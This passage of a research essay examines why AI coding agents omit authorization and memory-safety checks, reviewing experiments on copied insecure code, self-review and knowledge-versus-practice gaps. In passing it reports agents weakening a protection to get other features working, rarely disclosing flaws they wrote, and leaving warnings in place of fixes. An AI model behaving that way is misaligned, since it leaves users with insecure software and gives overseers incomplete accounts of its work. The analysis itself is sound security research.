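The effect of the security instructions in *Broken by Default* is also relevant to what the models knew. The instructions lowered the share of flagged programs from 64.8% to 60.8%, a drop of ten programs out of 250. Mistral Large wrote six fewer flagged programs, GPT-4o four fewer and Claude 3.5 Sonnet one fewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't change, and Llama 3.3 wrote one more.

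These instructions were more specific than a general cue, because they told the models to guard against integer overflow as well as to follow good security practice and write production-ready code. Yet the results for memory allocation hardly changed. In the three-prompt test, if a model fails after being told the rule, that suggests a capability gap. Here, though, most of the models could apparently recognise the same kind of flaw in review, so a lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

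The models may not have applied a standing instruction about overflow to one particular `malloc` call, or they may have added guards that the tool didn't accept. Blain and Noiseux blame the training data, because most C code on the internet has no guard at that point and the models may have learned that the unguarded call is correct. Vanta's researchers gave a similar explanation for missing controls.

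*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* also found that hints about vulnerabilities didn't solve the problem. It covers 12 combinations of agent and model on tasks from real projects. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the SWE-Agent tool produced working code for 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were secure. Both studies used older models than those that responded well to Wu and colleagues' reminder.

### The same gap in two copies of a project

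The newer evidence on self-review comes from the experiment by Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich in which agents filled in missing parts of real C and C++ projects. The experiment also tested where some of the flaws came from.

Sun and colleagues started with 20 known memory-safety flaws in five open-source projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the smart-card software OpenSC. For each flaw, they cut out the code that had contained it and described what the missing part should do, without mentioning the danger. Each project also had code elsewhere that did a similar job. They prepared two copies of the project with the same task, one where this similar code included the necessary safety check and one where it didn't.

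They then compiled the agent's version and ran it on an input known to crash the original flawed code. An attempt counted as secure if it compiled and didn't crash on that input, whether or not it otherwise worked correctly.

In one OpenSC task, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had to add two bytes to a file path with a maximum length. It searched the project and found a driver for another smart card that did the same. In the secure version of the project, that driver first checks that the path has room, and the agent copied the check along with the rest of the code. In the insecure version, where the driver lacks the check, the agent noted that the driver contained "the same path-allocation pattern", copied it, and produced a program that crashed on the test input.

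Across all 20 tasks, 91% of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts were secure in the secure copies, compared with 42% in the insecure ones. For each of the other four models, the rate was at least 25 percentage points lower in the insecure copies.

For the self-review, Sun and colleagues took flawed attempts that three models had made in the insecure copies and continued each conversation in two branches. In one they wrote, "Review the implementation you just wrote. Does it contain any bugs?" In the other they wrote, "Explain why you implemented the code this way." Neither branch included the other's prompt or response.

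| Model | Recognised the flaw | Cited code with a similar flaw as its model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| Average | 69.9% | 76.5% |

Judging from the percentages, each model had about 30 flawed attempts, so one attempt changes a model's score by about three percentage points and the differences between the models mean little.

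This is better evidence than the 70 of 89 because the researchers read the reviews themselves, counted only those that identified the exact flaw, and didn't mention security in their question. But they, too, asked only about flawed code, so we don't know how often the agents would have reported bugs in sound code. A review that lists many possible problems also has a good chance of including the right one.

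Memory may also have helped. The projects are public, and 64% of GLM 5.3's reasoning records for these tasks include a mention of recalling the original code. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original source in half of its attempts, though it had no network access. An agent that remembers the published fix can identify a missing check without working out why the code needs it.

The agents rarely mentioned the flaws before anyone asked. Opus 5.5 warned about the flaw in its closing message in 11.8% of its vulnerable attempts, and Opus 5 did so in 5.9%. GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never did. Opus 5.5 recognized the flaw about five times as often when asked a plain question about bugs, although the two rates come from somewhat different sets of attempts.

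That question gave the agent no new information about what the code should do, so this is a fairly clear elicitation gap. We couldn't conclude this as easily from a missing ownership check, because a model asked to look for bugs in the document application might recall a rule it had overlooked, but it might also start assuming that documents are private.

### Incorrect authorization in the backend tasks

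Unlike the C and C++ tasks, the 96 backend tasks have users with separate records. On these tasks, models lost an average of 3.4 points when the folder also contained up to five insecure applications. The loss ranged from 2.1 points for Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3. When the prompt also asked for the same structure and style as the existing services, GLM 5.3's loss doubled to 9.0.

Because these figures pool incorrect authorization (CWE-863) with other kinds of flaw, they don't show how much authorization alone suffered.

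Sun and colleagues also gave the neighbours one kind of flaw at a time. The new applications then failed tests for that flaw more often. The largest increases were for badly protected credentials, path traversal and cross-site scripting, not incorrect authorization. Flaws of one kind in the neighbours had only small and inconsistent effects on flaws of another kind, so a neighbour open to SQL injection doesn't seem to make an agent more likely to neglect access control. The existing code would probably have to lack an ownership check itself to make an agent more likely to omit one.

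The wording of the tasks may be one reason why authorization doesn't stand out. In the TemplateForge scenario, users store text templates, and the description specifies that they can list and search those "they own or that are marked public", so the agent doesn't need to infer that rule from neighbouring code. The description doesn't specify who may fill in and display a template, but an agent could reasonably apply the listing rule to that route too.

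Earlier results for these scenarios are consistent with this. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) used language models to generate and test the benchmark that the tasks come from. In seven of the scenarios that Sun and colleagues reused, between 94% and 98% of the working programs passed the test for incorrect authorization. If nearly every program already passes, secure neighbours can't raise the pass rate much, though insecure ones could still lower it.

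By contrast, only 3.1% of the working programs for a task board with a spreadsheet export passed the authorization test. The task may lead almost every model into the same mistake, or the test may check for something the specification doesn't state. Four reviewers examined a sample of the benchmark. They rated about a fifth of its scenario specifications as ambiguous and judged the CWE label correct for only 81% of the security tests. The results for CWE-863 are therefore a rough guide to ownership checks. They also come from older models, and Sun and colleagues later revised the tests.

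These pass rates are high compared with the results on Wu and colleagues' CWE-639 tasks, where 19.8% of attempts were both working and secure. But those tasks were built on flaws that people had already overlooked at least once.

### Copying an open route

An agent adding a route to an existing application has to read the surrounding code, as in the C projects, but the flaw concerns users and records, as in the backend tasks. Sun and colleagues didn't test this combination.

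Suppose the document application already has `GET /documents/:id`, whose query selects by identifier alone, and a developer asks an agent to add a route that returns a document's comments. The agent will probably open the existing handler to see how it reads the session and connects to the database. If it also copies the query, the comments route will have the same flaw. The backend results suggest this is more likely when several routes have the flaw, because going from one neighbour to five strengthened the effect for all three agents.

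So missing ownership checks could plausibly spread by copying, though how often this happens is unknown. The effect would be a few points if results for authorization resembled the pooled backend results, but it could be ten times as large if they resembled those for the C tasks.

The agents that built Toomey's portals and Vanta's upload handlers started in empty folders, so the omission can't have first come from copying existing files. An agent could still copy its own first route later in the same build. Composer 2.5 left the check out of viewing, downloading and commenting, which would fit that explanation. But Sonnet 5's default build checked permission for deletion and not for reading, so that agent wasn't just repeating one pattern.

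Agents can also get ownership checks wrong by copying secure code, which Sun and colleagues' design would not detect because it compares secure neighbours with insecure ones. A length check belongs wherever a path might be too long, but an ownership check belongs only with certain records. For example, a company application might correctly fetch public announcements by number alone. If an agent copies that route to serve employees' payslips, it creates an IDOR. It could make the opposite mistake by copying the ownership check from private documents into the shared wiki.

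For the same reason, a warning about copied bugs might not help much. Sun and colleagues warned the agents to be careful with existing code. In the C tasks, this narrowed the gap between secure and insecure surrounding code for every agent, but didn't close it. In the backend tasks, compared with an instruction to follow the existing style, the warning weakened both the good influence of secure code and the bad influence of insecure code. The agents seem to have relied less on all existing code rather than picking out the flawed parts, and in the payslip example the announcement route has no flaw to pick out.

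Sun and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because each flaw a team accepts becomes an example for the next agent. The worry is reasonable, but their experiments cover only one step of this process. In a real project, someone may fix the flaw before the next contribution, and secure examples can spread in the same way.

### What an agent's explanation can show

In 76.5% of cases, the agents explained their code by pointing to similar code with a similar flaw, but these explanations alone don't show that copying caused the flaws in those cases.

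The agents gave these explanations after the fact, when they could see the whole conversation, including the files they had opened. Anyone reading that record would notice that the new code closely resembles the old and could offer the same explanation. One way to check is to show the record to an unrelated model and ask why the agent wrote the code as it did. If its answers matched the agent's, the agent's account would be no better than an outsider's guess.

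Comparing the two copies of each project gives much better evidence, because only the surrounding code differed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which wasn't among the models asked to explain themselves, failed in 9% of its attempts beside secure code and 58% beside insecure code. The insecure code evidently caused most of the failures beside it.

It isn't clear, though, whether the insecure code caused the flaws or the secure code prevented them. Sun and colleagues had no neutral version of the C projects, since the tasks depend on the surrounding code. In the backend tasks, where they could remove the surrounding code, secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's result by 9.0 points and insecure code lowered it by only about 3.5. If the C tasks work in a similar way, the agent would often have left out the check even with no code to copy. An explanation such as "I followed the other driver" could then be true of the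 code the agent wrote but not explain why it left out the check.

Sun and colleagues go further and suggest that agents put consistency with the project ahead of security. That would require the agent to notice a conflict between the two. The message GPT-5.6 Sol wrote just before its edit in OpenSC shows that it was using the other driver as a pattern, but gives no sign that it had noticed the missing length check. Most of these models' reasoning is hidden, so it is hard to tell whether an agent noticed the danger and didn't mention it or never thought of it. The latter seems more likely to me because the agents so rarely warned anyone.

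The lack of ownership checks in existing code could be a good reason to leave one out of new code. If none of the existing document routes compares the owner with the session user, that is some evidence that the documents are shared, whereas a driver without a length check is no evidence that paths can't be too long. An agent that leaves the ownership check out of a new route and cites the others may have copied a flaw, or it may have inferred the access rule from the application, as a careful developer would.

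Just before the agent writes the route, an experimenter could copy the conversation and ask who may read a document, only in the copy so that the question doesn't affect the original. If the agent answers that only the owner may, but writes the query without an ownership check in the original, it has followed the existing code even though it could infer the rule. If it answers that every signed-in user may, the code matches its understanding of the application, and any mistake is in that understanding.

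## Knowing the authorization principle and writing code that follows it

Researchers can also test whether a model knows a security rule by quizzing it separately from any coding task. In *SoK*, a University at Buffalo study, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) quizzed ten models on secure coding and tested programs that the same models wrote. Nine of the ten scored at least 88% on the quiz, but even the best model's web applications both worked and withstood attack only 35% of the time. The researchers call this difference the knowledge-actuation gap, where "actuation" means applying a principle in code.

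Much of the difference comes from applications that didn't work at all, and the study has no separate result for ownership checks.

### A quiz, an attack and a judge

The study's framework, KAUGE (Knowledge-Actuation Unified Gap Evaluation), has three layers, the first of which measures knowledge. The researchers collected 456 rules, 218 from OWASP's secure coding practices and 238 from the CERT standards for C and C++. One language model turned the rules into questions with fixed answers, and another discarded the faulty ones, leaving 6,382. The questions cover what a rule requires, why breaking it is dangerous, how to apply it, and whether it is relevant in a given situation. A human checker agreed with 93 of the reference answers in a sample of 100.

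One sample question describes an endpoint that "returns another user's profile without a permission check". The model has to choose whether the cause is unsanitised input or a missing authorization check. The knowledge score, K, is a model's average across the four kinds of question and the three sets of rules.

In the second layer, the models write code for two benchmarks, with one attempt per task. CWEval has 119 short programming tasks, and each BaxBench task requires a complete web backend. The actuation score, A, is the share of all tasks on which the code passes the functional tests and withstands the attacks.

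The third layer examines how working code prevents attacks. For each attack, language models list the sets of principles that would each be enough to stop it. If user B requests user A's document, one set might be "take the user's identity from the session" and "compare it with the document's owner". Another might be "send every request through a shared authorization component" and "deny access by default". Two models then judge whether the code implements every principle in at least one set, and another model call settles their disagreements.

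### How BaxBench builds and attacks a backend

BaxBench has 28 scenarios. Each describes a backend in words and usually adds a formal list of its endpoints, with their inputs and outputs. Models write each backend in 14 frameworks across six languages, which makes 392 tasks.

The benchmark starts each finished application in an isolated container and sends requests to its endpoints, so the same tests work whether the code is in Python or Rust. Some requests check that the application does its job, and others try to exploit it. According to von Arx and colleagues, security experts wrote both kinds by hand. The two-user test for a missing ownership check would need only requests like these. Other exploits can also inspect the server's files, database and resource use, for example to see whether one request exhausted the memory. If an exploit succeeds, the benchmark records the flaw under its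 CWE number.

A successful exploit demonstrates unwanted behaviour, but code that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to another. Von Arx and colleagues therefore treat BaxBench's results as an upper bound on security, and attacks generated by their own tool for the same scenarios lowered that bound. For ownership checks, whoever writes the exploit also has to decide who may read the record. If the scenario doesn't specify this, the writer could count a shared wiki as vulnerable.

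### Knowledge and actuation scores

These are the scores of eight of the ten models, in percent.

| Model | K | A on CWEval | A on BaxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 92.3 | 60.5 | 34.2 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 90.5 | 58.8 | 34.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.1 | 55.5 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 91.3 | 47.1 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 91.7 | 40.3 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.6 | 41.2 | 3.8 |
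| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.2 | 29.4 | 0.5 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 74.4 | 21.8 | 0.5 |

The other two are versions of Qwen2.5-14B with extra security training, which slightly lowered their K. All ten models are small or fairly old, so their low BaxBench scores are a poor guide to how often today's leading models fail.

Patir and colleagues don't report K for access-control rules alone, or A for CWE-863 or CWE-639. Their closest measure of knowledge covers all of OWASP's rules, on which the four models they studied most closely scored between 93.7% and 96.5%. They list CWE-284, a broad access-control category that they label "missing authorization", among seven common flaws in BaxBench applications that worked but were insecure, but they don't say how many applications had it. So some models that understood web security rules well in general also wrote applications with authorization flaws, but the study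 doesn't establish how often, or whether those flaws were missing ownership checks.

### Four outcomes for working code

Working code has four possible outcomes, depending on whether it stops an attack and whether the judge finds the expected defence in it. The ownership examples in the table are invented for illustration. They assume that the documents are private, that the attack is B's request for document 41, and that the expected defence is to compare the document's owner with the session user.

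| Outcome | Attack | Judge finds the defence | Illustrative example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principled success | fails | yes | The query requires `owner_id` to match the session user |
| Secure by other means | fails | no | The query selects by identifier alone, but a rule in the database hides other users' rows |
| Compliant but vulnerable | succeeds | yes | The handler compares the owner with a user number that B supplies in the request |
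| Actuation failure | succeeds | no | The query selects by identifier alone, and nothing else checks the owner |

Principled success was the most common outcome for working code. The judge also classed 1,100 cases as secure by other means and 287 as compliant but vulnerable. On BaxBench, some of the 1,100 were protected by the framework or by authorization middleware. Semgrep's reviewers also raised many of their false alarms on code protected this way. The judge may have misclassified some of the 1,100, since its verdicts matched a human's about 82% of the time.

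Compliant but vulnerable code is easy to mistake for sound code because it contains a recognisable check. In one task, a model had to stop an attacker from inserting extra headers into a server's response. It checked that the attacker's text was valid UTF-8, a standard text encoding. The attack still worked because it relied on line breaks, which are valid UTF-8. The equivalent mistake with ownership is to compare the right field with the wrong user. The token-deletion endpoint that Yang and colleagues found is probably another example of compliant but vulnerable code.

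If a model often made this mistake after being told the ownership rule, that would suggest a capability gap. An actuation failure is harder to interpret. Patir and colleagues describe a model that put a user's input into a web page without escaping it, the step that stops a browser from running the input as code. They conclude that the model knew the principle but didn't recognise that it applied. That is plausible for escaping, because nearly every web page needs it. A missing ownership check might instead reflect an assumption that the documents are shared, and the four outcomes have no separate category for this.

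### What K minus A measures

Patir and colleagues report a gap between K and A of 47.9 points on CWEval and 72.9 on BaxBench. Averaging the gaps for the nine combinations of model and method in their main results gives 38.6 and 71.8. K minus A is a poor measure for the conclusion they draw from it, that models know the relevant principles but often fail to apply them.

A falls whenever an application doesn't work, whatever the reason. The published percentages correspond to these counts out of 392 BaxBench tasks.

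| Model | Did not work | Worked but insecure | Worked and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 342 | 35 | 15 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 186 | 72 | 134 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini in Codex | 164 | 64 | 164 |

Qwen2.5-14B would still have had a large knowledge-actuation gap if all its working applications had been secure. Its A would have risen only to 12.8%, 78 points below its K.

Some of the failures look like problems with the tools or the test environment. None of the Rust applications worked, with any model or method. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini got 32% of its Ruby applications to work when it wrote them directly, but none when it worked in Codex with access to files and a shell. A lack of security knowledge, or a failure to use it, seems unlikely to explain either result.

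Patir and colleagues acknowledge that BaxBench mixes security with the ability to build software. They also report the share of working applications that were secure, which is more useful here: 30% for Qwen2.5-14B and 65% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's 72 working but insecure applications are much better evidence of a security problem than the 58-point difference between its K and A.

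The two scores would differ even if every application ran, because a backend has to get many decisions right at once and a quiz question tests only one. Suppose an application needs 20 separate decisions and a model makes each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. It would get all 20 right in only 36% of applications (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). On a quiz that tested the same decisions one by one, it would score 95%, which is 59 points higher, with the same reliability on each decision. If each quiz question had two possible answers, a model that knows nothing could also get half of them right by guessing, but it would have almost no chance of producing a secure backend that way.

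Quiz questions also direct the model to the principle. The question about another user's profile mentions the absent permission check and offers a missing authorization check as one of two answers. Someone who asks for `GET /documents/:id` gives no such hint. The quiz question also makes clear that the endpoint is insecure, so the model doesn't have to decide whether profiles are public in this application. That decision can be the hard part, as Semgrep's false alarms about public profiles showed.

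K isn't specific to web applications either. The score weights the three sets of rules equally, so two-thirds of it comes from C and C++, and BaxBench uses neither language. A model's score on memory handling is weak evidence of whether it understands that user B shouldn't read user A's document.

The gap between what a model knows and what it does depends on the task. In Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini produced secure, working code on 91.6% of CWEval's short tasks, 0.7 points below its knowledge score (K). On BaxBench, with the same tools and the same K, it managed 41.8%, a gap of 50.5 points. Patir and colleagues infer, perhaps correctly, that the tools help a model apply what it knows at the right place in the code.

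### Models that know more also write more secure code

Across the ten models, those with a higher K tended to have a higher A. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.71 on CWEval and 0.63 on BaxBench. The BaxBench result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). These correlations suggest that answering security questions well is related to writing secure code.

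These correlations depend heavily on two models, though. CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-8B came last on the quiz and last, or tied for last, on both coding benchmarks. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.43 on CWEval and 0.29 on BaxBench. Three of the remaining eight models are also versions of the same Qwen model. Patir and colleagues report a stronger correlation of 0.75 across 18 combinations of model, method and benchmark, but those combinations include only four different values of K, so they aren't 18 independent cases.

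Among models with similar quiz scores, the score predicts very little about how often they write secure, working code. GPT-5-Nano and Qwen2.5-14B differ by 0.1 points on the quiz, but GPT-5-Nano produced secure, working backends about nine times as often. Most of these models may know the common rules too well for the quiz to distinguish between them.

The correlation could also come from general ability. A larger or better-trained model is likely to answer more questions correctly, write more programs that run, and make fewer mistakes overall. Security training is a partial check on this because it is meant to change one kind of knowledge while leaving the underlying model alone. But it didn't raise K for either version of Qwen2.5-14B, so the study couldn't test whether more knowledge would have produced more secure code.

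### Naming the principle in the prompt

If a model has learned a principle but does not recall it when writing code, naming the principle in the prompt should help. Patir and colleagues first tried a general security prompt. With it, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini passed the security test on 20 CWEval tasks it had failed before, and failed six it had passed. Most of the gains came from programs that had already worked but were insecure. An elicitation gap would produce this pattern, but none of these results are specific to authorization.

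They then named the principles relevant to each task. Averaged over both benchmarks, the share of working programs that were secure rose by 12.4 points compared with the original prompt. But fewer programs worked, and A fell by 1.1 points. Farinha got a similar result on BaxBench when a tool supplied security requirements.

Naming a principle seems to make models act on it more often, but it can also lead them to break something else. Selection may also explain part of the 12.4-point gain. If the prompt mainly broke programs that would have been insecure anyway, the secure share of the remaining programs would rise even if the model hadn't made any more programs secure.

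A principle such as "enforce authorization" also leaves open who may read a document, as the requirements from Farinha's tool did.

A fairer comparison would test one principle at a time in the same application. An experimenter could give a model a BaxBench specification that settles who may read each record and ask an open-ended question, "What must this endpoint check before it returns a record?" In a fresh session, the same model would write the backend from the same specification. For each backend that works, the experimenter would then test whether a second user can read the first user's records. If the model usually named the ownership check in the first session but left it out in the second, the cause couldn't be a missing rule, a broken application or a multiple-choice hint. The question would still draw the model's attention to the need for a check, which is the difference an elicitation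 gap is supposed to describe.

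## Access-control flaws in small and large generated applications

A model can know the ownership rule and write the check on most routes but still leave it off a few. Theori, a security company that sells an automated testing tool called Xint, thinks this becomes more likely as an application grows. Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* (July 2026) reports that authorization flaws made up 11% of the findings in small generated applications and 28% in a large one.

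Those percentages are shares of all the flaws Theori found, so they can rise even if models don't omit the ownership check more often. A study of 200 live applications gives better evidence on causes. Unstated rules accounted for about six times as many flaws in those applications as protections that an agent applied in only some places did.

### Theori's 28 applications

Five models built 27 small applications from scratch: Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 and Codex 5.3 from OpenAI. The applications were URL shorteners, which the Anthropic models built from a careful specification, and message boards, which models from both companies built from the request "make me a simple board", with no security guidance. The 28th application was Gnuboard7, a content management system (software for running a website) that an AI had rewritten from an older PHP program to make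 it more secure. Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* attributes all 28 applications to the five models, but Xint attributes only the 27 small ones to them and doesn't name the model that did the rewrite.

Theori scanned each application once with its own tool, merged the duplicates and checked what was left.

| | 27 small applications | Gnuboard7 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
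| Raw detections | 2,160 | 6,667 | 8,827 |
| Distinct findings | 260 | 253 | 513 |
| Confirmed findings | 196 | 238 | 434 |
| Authorization or IDOR | 22 (11%) | 66 (28%) | 88 (20%) |
| Resource exhaustion | 71 (36%) | 22 (9%) | 93 (21%) |

It is unclear what "confirmed" means. Xint describes proof-of-concept attacks that proved the 434 findings exploitable, but in its list of caveats it calls the same findings "not exploit-proven", because Theori checked them against the source code without running live attacks. Xint also says there that checking removed about 4% of the findings in each group, but its table implies 25% for the small applications and 6% for Gnuboard7. If many of the discarded reports from the small applications concerned authorization, discarding them would by itself have lowered those applications' 11%.

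The authorization category also includes flaws other than missing ownership checks, such as letting a user who manages board X edit board Y.

Theori found that the models usually added the right check in simple cases, such as stopping one user from editing another's post, though it had expected generated code to be full of IDORs. That looks much better than the result for Toomey's six portals, which all let users read each other's documents, but the tasks differ. Everyone is allowed to read the posts on a typical message board, so ownership matters mainly for editing and deleting.

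### Shares of findings and rates per endpoint

Suppose a group of small applications has 100 endpoints that need an ownership check, and ten lack it. A scan finds those ten flaws and 80 of other kinds, so missing ownership checks are 11% of the 90 findings. The developers then remove 54 of the other flaws by adding rate limits and making other fixes. The same ten ownership checks are still missing, but they are now 28% of the 36 remaining findings.

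The last row of the table adds an invented large application.

| | Endpoints needing a check | Checks missing | Other flaws | Share of findings | Share of endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small applications | 100 | 10 | 80 | 11% | 10% |
| The same after other fixes | 100 | 10 | 26 | 28% | 10% |
| Large application | 1,000 | 50 | 130 | 28% | 5% |

The large application has five times as many missing checks as the small ones, and missing checks make up a larger share of its findings, but its developer forgot the check half as often.

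Something similar explains part of Theori's result. Resource exhaustion, such as an endpoint that returns an unlimited number of records, was the most common flaw in the small applications but much less prominent in Gnuboard7. Without those flaws, the authorization shares would be 18% (22 of 125) in the small applications and 31% (66 of 216) in Gnuboard7, which is a narrower gap.

Gnuboard7 also had far more authorization flaws, 66 against an average of 0.8 per small application. But it is a much bigger program, and Xint gives no endpoint counts, so their flaw rates can't be compared directly. If each small application had ten endpoints that needed a check on the particular record, and no endpoint had more than one flaw, about 8% of those endpoints were flawed. Gnuboard7 would have the same rate with 810 such endpoints, and twice the rate with 405.

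To find out whether models become less reliable in larger applications, we would need to know what share of the endpoints that need an ownership check lack a working one, in small applications and in large ones.

Even if that share were higher in Gnuboard7, size might not be the reason. Theori tested only one large application and reports no scan of the older program, so some of the 66 flaws may have come from the older program's design. Findings of cross-site scripting and related flaws also rose, from 3 in the small applications to 32 in Gnuboard7. The usual defence against cross-site scripting is to escape text before displaying it, which doesn't depend on who owns a record. So Gnuboard7 seems to have been harder to secure in general.

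### A few gaps among hundreds of endpoints

Xint describes checking that a user owns a record as "local and easy". It hypothesizes that developers of large applications always miss a few endpoints because the access rule covers hundreds of them and depends on who is asking and on the state of the record.

This could happen even if the model's reliability stayed the same. Suppose a model writes the check correctly 98% of the time, independently at each endpoint. An application with ten endpoints has an 82% chance of having no gaps (0.98¹⁰). One with 300 endpoints has six gaps on average and a 0.2% chance of having none. A stronger version of Theori's claim would be that this rate falls as the application grows, perhaps because the agent loses track of the rule or of routes it wrote earlier.

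In either case, the model would lack the ability to apply the rule consistently. If it compares the owner with the session user on 294 of 300 routes, it has clearly retrieved the rule and can write the comparison, but it can't be relied on to do so on every route. To check this, an experimenter could state the rule and give the model the six remaining routes one at a time. If it got all six right, the difficulty would lie in covering the whole application.

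If the ownership rule never came up during generation, the model would omit the check from nearly every route, or from a whole group such as the routes that read data. A sentence about ownership in the prompt might fix that. It would help less with the six gaps, since the code already applies the rule in many places. A shared layer that denies access by default, or an automated test that requests every route as a second user, would be more useful.

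The example of boards X and Y doesn't fit Theori's explanation very well. The code may check on every endpoint that the user is a manager, but never check which board the user manages. Even an application with ten endpoints could test the wrong condition in this way. A model made the same kind of mistake when it replaced "the assigned nurse" with any nurse while translating written policies.

Tenzai's five coding agents also did worse on complex authorization rules, though the abstract published by AppSec Day Israel gives no count of authorization flaws among the 70 flaws Tenzai found. Large applications usually have both more endpoints and more complicated rules, so comparing a message board with a content management system can't separate the effects of the two.

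Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, gave Help Net Security another explanation. He said models struggle with flaws that require "system-level understanding". His example was resource exhaustion, where the model has to know how many requests a service should handle. If nobody has written that number down, the specification is incomplete, and even a model that was perfectly consistent between writing and reviewing code would have the same problem.

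### Two hundred live applications

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examines software that people built by describing what they wanted to an agent, with little review of the code. The researchers searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code and of Lovable, a platform that builds applications from descriptions. They kept projects in which an AI seemed to have written the first commit (a saved set of changes) and more than 85% of all commits and lines. This left 9,041 applications with a median of 8,254 lines of code. They audited 200 web applications that were live on the internet.

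Coding agents searched the 200 applications for flaws, and a model removed duplicates and reports that nobody could act on. Two of the researchers then judged each remaining candidate, also using the live website, and counted it only if both thought it was exploitable. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This left 1,186 flaws.

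Two outside researchers audited 20 of the applications without seeing the agents' reports and found no flaws that the agents had missed. The method also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, an application that OWASP made insecure on purpose for security training. That rate is surprisingly high given how many IDORs models missed in Semgrep's benchmark, but Juice Shop is famous, and the models had probably seen discussions of many of its flaws in their training data.

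Broken access control was the largest category, with 339 flaws (28.6%), and it affected 64% of the applications. About three-quarters of these flaws were in server code. The category includes many kinds of flaws besides missing ownership checks, such as endpoints that don't require a login, so the share of applications with an IDOR was probably well below 64%.

Deng and colleagues also compared applications of different sizes, counting flaws of every kind.

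| Lines of code | Applications | Flaws per application | Flaws per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 15 | 2.13 | 0.85 |
| 5,000 to 8,000 | 78 | 4.31 | 0.67 |
| 8,000 to 20,000 | 83 | 6.28 | 0.53 |
| Over 20,000 | 24 | 12.38 | 0.22 |

Larger applications had more flaws, but fewer per line of code. This suggests that agents don't become more careless as an application grows, but the evidence is weak. The table doesn't separate access-control flaws from others, and line count is a poor measure of how many endpoints need an ownership check. The auditing agents may also have missed more flaws in the larger applications.

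### Unstated rules and uneven protection

Two of the researchers also read the code, comments and commit history behind each flaw to work out how it arose. In 658 cases (55.5%), the code broke what they call a hidden security rule, a requirement for secure code that the user's request didn't mention. Another 174 flaws (14.7%) came from designs meant for a demonstration, such as placeholder permission logic. In 100 cases (8.4%), the agent weakened a protection to get something else working.

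The closest match to Theori's explanation is "incomplete change propagation", which caused 110 flaws (9.3%). In one application, the agent wrote a function to check API keys and attached it to a new group of routes, but left 11 older handlers unprotected. In another case, an agent added a route that bypassed a protection the rest of the application already had.

These counts cover every kind of flaw. Deng and colleagues say that hidden rules and incomplete propagation were both common causes of broken access control, but they don't give separate figures for broken access control or divide the causes by application size. If Theori is right, incomplete propagation should cause a larger share of the flaws as applications grow, and Deng and colleagues' data could be used to check this.

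The hidden rules include both specification gaps and elicitation gaps, and a second experiment helps distinguish them. The researchers chose 70 flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and had an agent build the same feature again. They tried eight combinations of model, prompt and tools, with three runs of each. With a short, non-expert prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra reproduced flaws from hidden rules in 16 of 66 runs (24%). When the prompt also asked for production-ready code, the count fell to 4 of 66 (6%). That request doesn't include any of the rules, so the drop suggests an elicitation gap for many of the requirements. Incomplete propagation fell from 4 of 30 runs to 1, but those numbers are too small to conclude much.

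The agent reproduced flaws of all kinds in 46% of runs when the prompt contained detailed technical instructions, compared with 26% for the short prompt. Deng and colleagues think the agent followed these instructions more literally and used less of its own judgment about security.

Agents sometimes raised the problem but didn't fix it. Across all eight combinations, 434 runs reproduced the original flaw. In 90 of these, the agent acknowledged the risk, often adding a warning or a comment instead of writing secure code.

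Small applications can be unevenly protected too. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (2026) describes a test by DryRun Security, which sells automated code review. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini each built a racing game, one feature at a time. All three wrote a correct login check for ordinary web requests but did not apply it to the game's WebSockets, connections that stay open for live messages.

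Every agent missed the same place, so this was probably not a random slip that becomes likely across hundreds of endpoints. WebSocket connections reach the server by a separate route, and a check on ordinary requests doesn't cover them unless someone applies it there too. The test concerned authentication, but an ownership check could fail in the same way. In the document application, an agent might protect `GET /documents/:id` and then add live updates that send the text of A's document to B.

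## Whether a review pass repairs the omission

Many developers have a model review code before release, so if an agent protects the main document route but leaves its live updates open, the omission may still be fixed, provided the review ends in a correct repair. Sonnet 5's hardening pass on one of Toomey's portals left every document open. Even a model that reports an IDOR can fix only one of several affected routes, or write a check so strict that it locks out people with permission.

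Most evidence that models fix their own security mistakes concerns other flaws, such as command injection and weak encryption. As of early October 2026, no published experiment seems to have counted missing ownership checks before and after a coding agent ran its own review command, such as Claude Code's `/security-review`. The closest evidence comes from tests on generated course websites. In two of the cases tested, every listed flaw was an IDOR. The model repaired the flaws in one case in a single pass. In the other, it blocked the attacks but broke functions that it never fully restored.

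### Four steps in a repair

Suppose the document application has grown. A still owns document 41, and B still has no right to see it. A has invited C to read it, which the application records as a row in the `shares` table. D is an administrator and may read everything. One route shows a document and another downloads it, and both select the document by its identifier alone.

To repair this, a model has to:

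1. notice that neither route checks who is making the request;
2. infer the rule, which admits the owner, invited collaborators and administrators;
3. apply it to every route that returns the document;
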